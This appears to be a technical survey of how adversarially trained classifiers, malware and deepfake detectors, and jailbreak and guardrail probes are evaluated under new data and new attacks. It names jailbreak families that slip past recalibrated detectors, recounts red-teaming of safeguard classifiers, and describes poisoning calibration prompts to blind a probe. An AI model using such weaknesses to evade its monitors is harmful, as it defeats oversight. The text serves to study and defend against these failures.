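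Adversarial training can also lead a classifier to rely on features that don't carry over to new data. Suppose an animal's ear shape always identifies its species but changes the input by 0.02 in either direction. The background changes it by 0.5 and matches the species in 90% of the training images. An attacker with a budget of 0.031 can reverse the ear feature but not the background. A classifier that uses the ears has 100% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% robust accuracy, while one that uses the background has 90% on both. Adversarial training therefore favours the second classifier. At a new location where the background matches the species only half the time, that classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, with or without an attack.

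Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi proved in 2022 that this problem occurs in a simple linear model. With ℓ∞ attacks, it occurs there only if the misleading features have a larger scale than the reliable ones, as in the example. They also found that twenty adversarially trained image models relied on backgrounds more than ordinarily trained models did. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) found that, across 55 ImageNet models, those that resisted attacks better tended to do worse on natural shifts without an attack than others with the same architecture.

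To investigate which explanation applies, a developer with enough labelled data from the new source can adversarially train a second classifier on part of it. If that classifier also has low robust accuracy on the remaining data, the budget is probably too large for the new data, and more varied training data won't help much. If it does much better, the first classifier probably learned features that don't carry over. TerraIncognita looks like the second case. Networks reached about 53% robust accuracy at camera locations included in training and 4% at an unseen one, so the budget was not too large for pictures of this kind in general.

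## Testing new data and new attacks together

A deployed classifier often encounters unfamiliar data and unfamiliar attacks at the same time. For example, a malware detector trained in spring has to recognise the following autumn's malware, and malware writers may also have found new ways to disguise it by then. The tests in the last two sections change only the attack or only the data, so a developer can run both kinds of test and still not know what happens when the attack and the data change together.

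### Why the two losses may not add up

Suppose a classifier has 80% robust accuracy on familiar data under the attack used in training. Its accuracy falls to 60% under a new attack on familiar data, and to 65% under the old attack on new data. If these losses of 20 and 15 points added up, accuracy under the new attack on new data would be 45%, but a test of that combination gives 25%. The additional 20-point loss comes from the interaction between dataset shift and threat shift, which neither separate test can detect.

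Write A and P for the attack and data used in training, and B and Q for the new attack and the new data. The interaction is

R(B, Q) − R(B, P) − R(A, Q) + R(A, P) = 25 − 60 − 65 + 80 = −20.

A negative value means the combination is worse than expected from the separate losses. An interaction also explains why the order of the changes mattered in the earlier breakdown of the gap between reported accuracy and accuracy in use.

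A large negative interaction can arise when a classifier has two ways to get the right answer. Suppose a detector flags a program if it finds either suspicious code or an odd file header. If an attacker hides the code in files with odd headers, the detector still catches them by their headers. It also catches a new family of malware with ordinary headers, because it still finds the code. But if the attacker hides the code in the new family, the detector finds neither sign and misses every file.

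The interaction can also be positive. If the new family never contained the suspicious code, hiding such code gains the attacker nothing. Low scores can also make the interaction positive. If the new attack alone had lowered robust accuracy from 80% to 30%, and the new data alone had lowered it to 35%, adding the two losses would predict −15%. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so the interaction would have to be positive.

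The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. If each change instead preserved a fixed share of the correct answers, the prediction would be 80 × (60/80) × (65/80) = 49%, and the shortfall would be 24 points instead of 20. A developer should therefore publish all four robust accuracies along with the interaction.

### The source-by-attack grid

With several sources and attack types, the results form a grid. This one is invented and contains the example above.

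| Data | Training attack | Rotation | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar source | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| New source 1 | 65% | 25% | 54% |
| New source 2 | 72% | 53% | 61% |

The first row is the usual test of new attacks and the first column is the usual test of new data. Together they fill five of the nine cells. Three of the other four are within a point of what adding the losses predicts. Only rotation on the first new source is much worse than predicted, and a developer who tested a single combined case could easily have missed it.

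The developer can fill the whole grid using one trained classifier, so the extra cells require more attack runs but no more training. The developer should use the same budgets and search effort in every row, and add a column for unaltered records. Combining leave-one-source-out with leave-one-attack-out testing requires training more classifiers. With four sources and three attack types, the combined test needs 4 × 3 = 12 classifiers, each trained without one source and one attack type, compared with 4 + 3 = 7 for the two separate tests.

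The interaction estimate is less precise than the estimate for any single cell because it combines four measurements. With 1,000 independent records per cell, the 95% interval is about ±2.5 points for the cell at 80% and ±5.6 points for the interaction of −20 points. With 100 records per cell, the interval for the interaction widens to ±18 points. Running both attacks on the same records usually narrows the interaction's interval somewhat.

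In *OODRobustBench*, Li and colleagues filled the first row and first column but left empty the cells that combine new data with new attacks. Their overall score is the mean of the dataset-shift and threat-shift scores. In the invented example, those scores are 60% and 65%, so the mean is 62.5%, but the classifier scores only 25% under both shifts together.

Few researchers have tested classifiers on new data and new attacks together. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites a survey which found that researchers rarely evaluate robustness and generalisation in the same study. The paper itself measures both for each detector, but separately. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-generated media without proposing a new defence, calls the combination of optimised attacks and the changes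 that sharing platforms make to images insufficiently studied. Four studies from 2025 and 2026, two on malware and two on images, do test adversarially trained classifiers under both kinds of change, but none reports how the two interact.

### Malware detectors that adapt every month

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that its operator updates monthly. AdvDA converts each program file into an image, which a neural network then classifies. It keeps up with new malware through domain-adversarial training, which aligns the features of older and newer files but isn't designed to resist attacks.

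In each month from July to November, the researchers updated the detector with the older data (March to May 2024) and 500 labelled files from that month, then tested it on the next month's malware. In each of the five test months, 35% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

They used two attacks:

- The feature attack is PGD on the numbers that the detector reads. The attacker has full access to the detector, but the altered numbers need not correspond to any working program.
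- The file attack changes the program file itself and preserves what the program does. The attacker sees only the score that the detector gives each file.

The nine configurations were the undefended detector, six versions trained against the feature attack and two trained against the file attack. The six covered every combination of two budgets (2/255 and 8/255) and three ways of treating the older data. All eight defended versions trained on altered copies of the newer data, so the main difference within each group was whether they also trained on altered copies of the older data.

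Li, Akil and Bertino measured the attack success rate with the detector set to wrongly flag 0.5%, 1% or 2% of harmless files (its false-positive rate). They attacked only malware that all nine configurations had caught. This makes the comparison fair, but it limits the test to the malware that is easiest to detect, and it left as few as 54 files to test in one month.

The table gives averages over the five windows and three false-positive rates.

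| Trained against | Older data | Success of feature attack, 2/255 | Success of feature attack, 8/255 | Success of file attack | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unaltered | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Feature attack, 2/255 | Unaltered | 28.6% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% |
| Feature attack, 2/255 | Altered | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| File attack | Unaltered | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
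| File attack | Altered | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Adversarial training worked when it matched the attack, reducing the success rate of the feature attack from 100% to 3.2% and that of the file attack from 13% to 5.1%. But the detectors trained against the file attack had no protection from the feature attack. The file attack succeeded on 10% to 15% of malware across the six detectors trained on features, compared with 13% for the undefended detector. These differences mean little, because the file attack's success rate against the undefended detector varied between months with a standard deviation of almost 9 percentage points.

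Even a larger budget for the same attack overcame much of the protection from training, as the 8/255 column shows. Training at 8/255 lowered the attack's success rate at that budget to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware.

The file attack is much stronger against some other detectors. On the same test malware, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against one that reads a file's raw bytes. Li, Akil and Bertino suggest that AdvDA's image network largely ignores the small, local changes the file attack makes. Training against this attack might therefore have a very different effect on a detector that starts out more vulnerable. The 3.2% figure for the feature attack also comes from 20-step PGD alone, and a stronger attack might succeed more often.

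All of these tests used malware from later months, so the study fills only the new-data row of the grid. The protection may have failed to carry over because the data were new, or it may have failed on the old data too. The second possibility is plausible because, on photographs, training on small pixel changes gave almost no protection against rotations. The researchers had set aside a quarter of the March to May malware for testing. Running both attacks on those files would fill the missing row without further training.

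### Whether to alter the older data

The second finding is that altering the older data was essential against the feature attack. It cut attack success from 28.6% to 3.2% and lowered detection of unaltered malware by less than 2 points. A variant altered the older data to change the detector's predictions as much as possible, whatever the correct label. It did about as well, with 3.7% attack success and 69.0% detection.

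Altering the older data reduced the file attack's success rate only from 5.1% to 3.2%. It also lowered detection of unaltered malware by 32 to 44 percentage points (written as 32–44% in the paper), depending on the false-positive rate. Each monthly update took 18.4 hours instead of 0.76, and almost all of that time was spent attacking the older files.

Li, Akil and Bertino explain the difference by arguing that PGD changes are similar enough across files for resistance learned on older malware to help with newer malware, whereas the file attack tailors its changes to each program. They did not test this explanation directly. Another possible reason for the lost detection is that the altered malware replaced the unaltered older malware in training instead of being added to it. Keeping both might have made the loss much smaller, but none of the five defence variants did so.

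The result shows that reusing one training recipe for every attack is risky. "Alter everything" was the best choice for one attack and a very bad one for the other. A developer who compared only attack success would have picked it both times and ended up with a detector that misses more than two thirds of ordinary malware. For each attack that matters, the developer should train with and without altered older data, then compare both attack success and detection of unaltered malware.

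Li, Akil and Bertino propose running two specialised detectors when attackers might use either method, and flagging a file if either detector flags it. They have not tested this. Two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files could together wrongly flag up to 2%.

### Giving the attacker new options

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested adversarially trained Android malware detectors on malware from the two years after training. Detectors trained against one attack also resisted a second attack that chose differently from the same set of alterations. The first attack succeeded 9.9% of the time and the second 16.3%.

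New alterations were much more damaging. McFadden and colleagues trained detectors against an attacker who had only half of the possible alterations, then gradually gave the attacker the rest. Average attack success rose from 8.7% to 91.3%. As in the Windows study, the researchers did not run a matching test on malware from the training period, so nobody knows how much the age of the training data contributed.

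They also found that updating a detector to recognise new malware can weaken its resistance to attacks. Without updates, the adversarially trained detectors resisted attacks over three years but became poor at recognising ordinary new malware. Monthly updates with newly labelled files greatly improved ordinary detection, but raised attack success from 0.1% to 19.4%. When the updates also included altered copies of the new malware, attack success stayed at 0.6% and ordinary detection was nearly as good as with any other method. The attackers in this last experiment did not adapt to the updated detectors, so 0.6% is probably too low.

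### Deepfake detectors on a second dataset

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, come closest to filling a two-by-two grid. They trained five deepfake detectors on FaceForensics++, a dataset of real and faked faces, and tested them on held-out images from that dataset and on Celeb-DF-V2, whose faces were swapped by a different method. They attacked the detectors with FGSM, PGD and FPBA, each with an ℓ∞ budget of 9/255. FPBA also alters the frequency patterns that some detectors rely on. For adversarial training, altered images made up 20% of the training data.

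In one experiment, the detectors were trained on two of the attacks and tested on the third. The table gives the average percentage of attacked images that the five detectors got wrong. The attacker made these images using an undefended detector of the same design.

| Attack left out | Familiar dataset, undefended | Familiar dataset, trained on the other two | New dataset, undefended | New dataset, trained on the other two |
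|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPBA | 85.8% | 35.7% | 45.5% | 64.1% |
| FGSM | 71.7% | 29.7% | 48.4% | 55.5% |
| PGD | 99.6% | 29.7% | 65.1% | 68.1% |

On the familiar dataset, adversarial training helped a lot, even against the attack left out of training. On the new dataset, it made the detectors worse than undefended ones in all three cases. The same happened when the attacker used a detector of a different design. A developer who had tested new attacks only on the familiar dataset would have concluded that adversarial training was worth using.

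Averaging over the attacks, and adding the results for detectors trained on all three, gives the grid in terms of robust accuracy.

| Data | Attack included in training | Attack left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar dataset | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| New dataset | 40.9% | 37.4% |

Leaving the attack out of training lowers robust accuracy by 30.6 points on familiar data, and changing the dataset lowers it by 58.0 points under familiar attacks. If these losses simply added, robust accuracy with both changes would be 10.3%. The actual figure is about 27 points higher, but this positive interaction is no reason for optimism. Undefended detectors had 47.0% robust accuracy on the new dataset, so the change of data had already cancelled the whole benefit of the training and left little for an unfamiliar attack to remove. The interaction is also only a rough figure because the two columns come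 from different training runs.

Other kinds of adversarial training did little better on the new dataset. Training on FGSM alone raised the error rate under attack from 53.0% to 66.1%. Training on PGD alone raised it to 58.4%, although it gave a 10% improvement on the paper's other measure, the average relative reduction in attack success. Training on FPBA alone lowered the error rate, but only to 47.5%. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors overfitted to the traces that attacks leave in familiar images.

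Some of the errors on the new dataset would have occurred without any attack, because the detectors were already less accurate there. That lower accuracy can't easily explain why adversarial training made things worse. When there was no attack, adversarial training slightly improved the ranking of real and fake images, raising the AUC on the new dataset from 79.8% to between 81.7% and 82.9%.

The experiment is narrower than its title suggests. The three attacks share one budget, so none is a new type by the check described earlier. The altered training images came from a fixed collection, so the results may not apply to min-max training, which attacks the current classifier at every step. Because the attacker always worked from undefended detectors, an adaptive attack would probably lower the 98.9% considerably.

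### How often adversarial training backfires

Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) developed the method that the deepfake study borrowed. In *DUMB and DUMBer*, they applied it to three simpler tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. They collected images from Bing and Google and varied the network design and the balance between classes. They ran about 130,000 evaluations with 13 attacks and ten training strategies, one of which used no altered images.

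Adversarial training made the classifier more vulnerable in 20.5% of comparisons. The measure is relative, so a rise in attack success from 4% to 6% counts as a 50% deterioration. Nearly three quarters of these failures involved attacks that had succeeded less than 20% of the time before adversarial training, and only 1.4% involved attacks that had succeeded more than 80% of the time.

Changing the source of the images hardly affected how often the training backfired. In the evaluations with gradient-based and similar attacks, the attacker and target used the same search engine in half of all cases and 52% of the failures. A difference in network design mattered more, as it was present in two thirds of the evaluations and 81% of the failures. The deepfake results may have been different because Bing and Google probably return much more similar images than two collections of fakes made by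 different methods. Even so, in the hardest task, telling men from women, adversarial training helped much less when the attacker's images came from the other search engine.

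## Setting the alarm threshold and stating a robustness claim

Developers usually run a detector on harmless data and set its alarm threshold to allow a fixed share of false alarms. The Windows malware study, for example, allowed 0.5%, 1% or 2%. If harmless inputs score differently after deployment, the actual share of false alarms changes, even if the detector still ranks attacks above harmless inputs.

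### How good ranking can hide a bad threshold

Suppose 100 curated harmless prompts get the scores 1 to 100, one each. Flagging every score above 95 flags five of them. Real users' harmless prompts are less tidy and score 20 points higher, from 21 to 120, so the same threshold flags 25 out of 100. If every attack scores above 130, the AUC is 1 on both sets, because it depends only on how the prompts rank by score.

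Raising the threshold to 115 brings false alarms back to 5%, but it can make the detector miss attacks. Suppose every prompt in one family of attacks scores 113.5. That is higher than the scores of 93 of the 100 prompts from real users, so the AUC for this family is 0.93, yet the detector misses the whole family. A threshold of 113 would catch all of it, with 7% false alarms.

### A test of jailbreak detectors

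*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found both problems when it tested four jailbreak detectors on four language models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. The detectors read a model's internal signals, such as its activations. They had no adversarial training and nobody adapted the attacks to them, so the results are ordinary detection rates.

For each detector, they set a threshold that gave 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured false alarms on 500 prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users, reset the threshold using other ToxicChat prompts, and measured again. The table gives the results for a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious.

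| Language model | False alarms, threshold from Dolly | False alarms, threshold from ToxicChat | Attacks detected, threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% |

At a false-alarm rate of 23.6%, 100,000 harmless requests produce 23,600 false alarms instead of the planned 5,000. If the same traffic also contains 100 attacks, spread evenly over the twelve families, MTK with the Dolly threshold on Llama-2 catches about 96 of them, but only about one alarm in 246 is a real attack.

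With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise a 5% false-alarm rate to about 9%, but most of the detectors' rates were higher than that. Some of MTK's harmless reference prompts came from Dolly, so it scored other Dolly prompts as unusually safe, and its threshold ended up too low. The other detectors also raised too many false alarms. On WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded 5%, counting a simpler detector that reads only the text.

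*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector of backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. On new kinds of text, the detector could still separate triggered from clean inputs, but its threshold no longer suited the data. The paper recommends resetting the threshold on representative traffic instead of training a new detector for every dataset.

### What recalibration repaired

Resetting the threshold using real users' prompts brought MTK's false alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but detection fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Some attack families went almost entirely undetected.

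| Language model | Families detected less than 20% of the time |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Zulu (3.4%), SAA (11.4%) |
| Llama-3 | SAA (0.2%) |
| Mistral | AutoDAN (10.8%), DrAttack (12.4%) |
| Vicuna | SAA (2.6%), Zulu (10.8%) |

SAA adds an optimised string to a request, Zulu translates the request into Zulu, AutoDAN evolves prompt templates automatically, and DrAttack splits a request into parts. MTK's AUC was at least 0.85 for every family in the table. On Llama-2, its detection of SAA would rise from 11.4% to 100% if the developer accepted 7.6% false alarms instead of 5.4%, much as in the invented example. At a stricter target of 1% false alarms, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any language model.

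Changing the reference prompts can improve detection of one attack family and worsen detection of others, so a developer who fixes one weakness has to test every family again. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell, and average detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

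### Conformal prediction under attack

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold with a provable false-alarm rate. Suppose a developer scores 199 harmless prompts and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. If a new harmless prompt is exchangeable with those 199 and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. The proof holds for any detector, good or bad, but it requires exchangeability.

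*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) shows how much the false-alarm rate can rise when new data differ from the calibration data. A guardrail for AI agents raised no alarms on 192 calibration replies. If the replies were exchangeable, the chance of an alarm on the next one would be at most 1 in 193, or about 0.5%. On legitimate tasks with new request templates and source formats, the false-alarm rate was 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for another.

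The same method can produce a set of possible labels instead of an alarm:

1. For each calibration record, subtract the probability that the classifier gives the correct label from 1.
2. With 99 records and a target of 90%, take the 90th smallest of these scores as the cut-off.
3. For a new input, list every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

By the same ranking argument, the list contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. This percentage, called coverage, isn't the same as accuracy. A list of every possible label always contains the correct one, so a developer should also report how long the lists are.

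An attack breaks the guarantee because attacked inputs are not exchangeable with unaltered calibration records. Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, so the list includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A photograph of a cat gets 0.5 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.15 for "fox", so the list is "cat, dog". If an attacker lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.25, the correct label drops off the list.

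One remedy is to attack the calibration records too, which raises the cut-off and lengthens the lists. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) found that coverage rises with the attack budget used in calibration and falls with the attacker's budget. If the attack and the budget are the same in calibration and testing, the records are exchangeable again and the coverage guarantee holds again.

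A developer rarely knows the attacker's budget, so Qian and Xing also looked for a range of budgets over which coverage stays close to its target, for example between 88% and 92% for a target of 90%. Their theory predicts that a larger calibration budget moves this range towards stronger attacks without widening it, but in their image experiments the range also widened. Adversarially trained models needed much shorter lists than ordinary models did.

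All of these experiments used the one-step FGSM attack, so the results don't show that coverage would hold against PGD or AutoAttack. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) describes a method for detecting network intrusions that has a similar limit. The method's guarantee covers random changes drawn in the same way for calibration and testing, but the paper explicitly excludes optimised attacks and attackers who take the threshold into account.

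Other methods lengthen the lists enough to keep the guarantee under the worst alteration within a budget, as *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) explains. This result is much stronger because it doesn't depend on which attack is used. But the guarantee doesn't cover alterations outside the budget, and the unaltered inputs must still be exchangeable with the calibration data, so it doesn't extend to a new hospital or to next year's malware.

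### What a robustness claim should include

A claim about an adversarially trained classifier should name the data sources, the attack types and their budgets, and what the attacker knew. It should give accuracy on unaltered records and the result in every cell of the source-by-attack grid, then the worst cell and the union robustness for each source. A claim about a detector should also state the threshold, the harmless data used to set it, and the false-alarm rate on data from where the detector is used.

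The invented grid from the previous section, with more invented figures for unaltered images and union robustness, can serve as an example.

| Data | Unaltered | Small pixel changes | Rotation | Recolouring | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar source | 91% | 80% | 60% | 70% | 51% |
| New source 1 | 84% | 65% | 25% | 54% | 19% |
| New source 2 | 87% | 72% | 53% | 61% | 44% |

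A weak wording of this result would be:

> Adversarial training makes the classifier robust, with 80% accuracy under attack.

The figure is correct, but it is the highest of the nine robust accuracies, and the sentence omits the data, the attack and the budget. A sound wording is longer:

> Adversarial training used PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on photographs from one source. The test used 1,000 new photographs from that source and 1,000 from each of two others. The attacker knew the model's parameters and could use AutoAttack at the training budget, rotations of up to 30 degrees, or recolouring within a published limit. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was 84% to 91%. Robust accuracy ranged from 80% (pixel changes, training source) to 25% (rotation, new source 1). Union robustness was 51% on the training source, 19% on new source 1 and 44% on new source 2. Stronger attacks could lower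 both robust accuracy and union robustness, and the test did not cover other sources or attack types.

The full grid should accompany this paragraph, along with the same grid for an ordinarily trained classifier. Readers need both to see whether adversarial training helped. In the deepfake study, adversarial training made detectors worse on the new dataset.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, come close to this format. They tested probes that read the activations of Google's Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes' training data contained attacks but no jailbreaks. The probe they selected had an overall error of 2.64%, a weighted average that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. They also published its error on each kind of data:

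| Data | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% false alarms |
| Harmless conversations about security | 11.5% false alarms |
| Short attacks | 8.6% missed |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% missed |
| Attacks rewritten by another model | 42.5% missed |

A reader who saw only the 2.64% wouldn't know that the probe missed over 40% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues call these rewrites adaptive red teaming, but in the final version each attack was rewritten without feedback from the probe, so an attacker who kept trying could probably do better.

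### What twelve attack families can show

With 1,000 photographs, the 95% interval for the worst cell above is about ±2.7 points. Like the interval for the prompt detector tested on 17 datasets, it doesn't cover new sources. It also doesn't cover new attacks. For those, the sample size is the number of sources or attack types tested, which is usually very small.

Suppose a developer tests twelve attack families chosen at random and none succeeds. If a share p of all families could succeed, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹², which equals 5% when p is about 22%. So at 95% confidence, up to about 22% of families could still succeed, even if the developer ran 500 prompts from each family tested. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 families with no successes, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

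The same arithmetic applies to data sources. A classifier that passes its test at four randomly chosen hospitals could still fail at up to 53% of hospitals.

Related attack families provide less evidence than independent ones. Three of the twelve families in the jailbreak study use the same persuasion method and differ only in the language model that wrote the prompts. Counting these three as one leaves ten families and raises the limit to 26%.

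Even these limits are too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the twelve families are a random sample of the attacks the detector will meet. Researchers usually test public attacks, and developers may have designed the detector with those attacks in mind. An adaptive attacker also doesn't choose at random. If only one family in a hundred works, the attacker can keep trying until they find it and then use it every time, or can invent a new one. The 22% therefore can't be used to predict how often such an attacker will succeed. Tehabsim and colleagues likewise warn that their own intervals don't cover unseen jailbreak strategies.

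### How laboratories test safeguard classifiers

Besides testing on held-out data, AI laboratories pay people to attack the system and run it on real traffic. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check a language model's inputs and outputs and block content that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their training data include automatically generated attacks, so they are adversarially trained in a loose sense, without the min-max step.

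Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on the great majority of questions in a domain. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had submitted a method that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical.

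The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons alone. They tested it on 5,681 attacks that used techniques and text alterations left out of the training data augmentation, much as in leave-one-attack-out testing. It blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The 3,000 hours of attacks tested the earlier system, not this one, so it would be wrong to combine them with the 0.38-point increase in a single claim.

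*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the next-generation system both on real traffic and against paid attackers. In a month-long shadow deployment, in which the classifier scored requests without blocking them, it flagged 0.05% of requests. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

An earlier version of the new system had five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 1.7, so finding only one is weak evidence of an improvement. Null results can also mislead. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the earlier version, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

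Results like these also go out of date. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), published a few months later, reports that a well-resourced attacker could still evade Anthropic's deployed classifiers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreak for two of the models it covers and marks such results with a ">" sign to distinguish them from measured values.

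### When to test again

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| The detector changes, or the model whose activations it reads | Reset the threshold and rerun every attack on the new version |
| New users, languages or products bring different harmless inputs | Measure false alarms and robust accuracy on the new source |
| Someone publishes a stronger attack of a known type | Run it on stored test records from every source |
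| A new attack type appears | Add a column to the grid |
| The developer adds training or reference data to fix a weakness | Retest all attack types, including those the detector already resisted |
| Monitoring finds a change in incoming data | Label a sample of recent inputs and test on it |

A model update is easy to overlook because the detector stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on one version of a language model, set thresholds for a 1% false alarm rate, and then replaced the model with a later version. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another comparison, the false alarm rate fell sharply, and the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so a developer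 who monitored only the AUC would have missed these changes.

Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts restored the false-alarm rate in all nine comparisons in the first part of the study. Resetting it requires no new labels, but the stored prompts need protection from tampering. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts can raise it sharply. When Shire and Kim added such prompts, the probes flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts.

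New attacks are another reason to retest. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes how Sangfor, a security vendor, monitored its guardrail from April to June 2026 and picked out six threats that got past it. Three were new jailbreak techniques and three were kinds of harmful content the guardrail had not covered. Sangfor trained a new version in response to each.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) detects some changes automatically by comparing a batch of recent images with a stored set of unaltered ones. It pools the two sets, splits the pool at random into two new sets many times, and raises an alarm if the original sets differ more than nearly all the random pairs do. This controls the false-alarm rate as long as harmless inputs stay the same. A harmless change, such as a new camera, can also set off the alarm, so the developer has to inspect the images before concluding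 that anyone is attacking the classifier.
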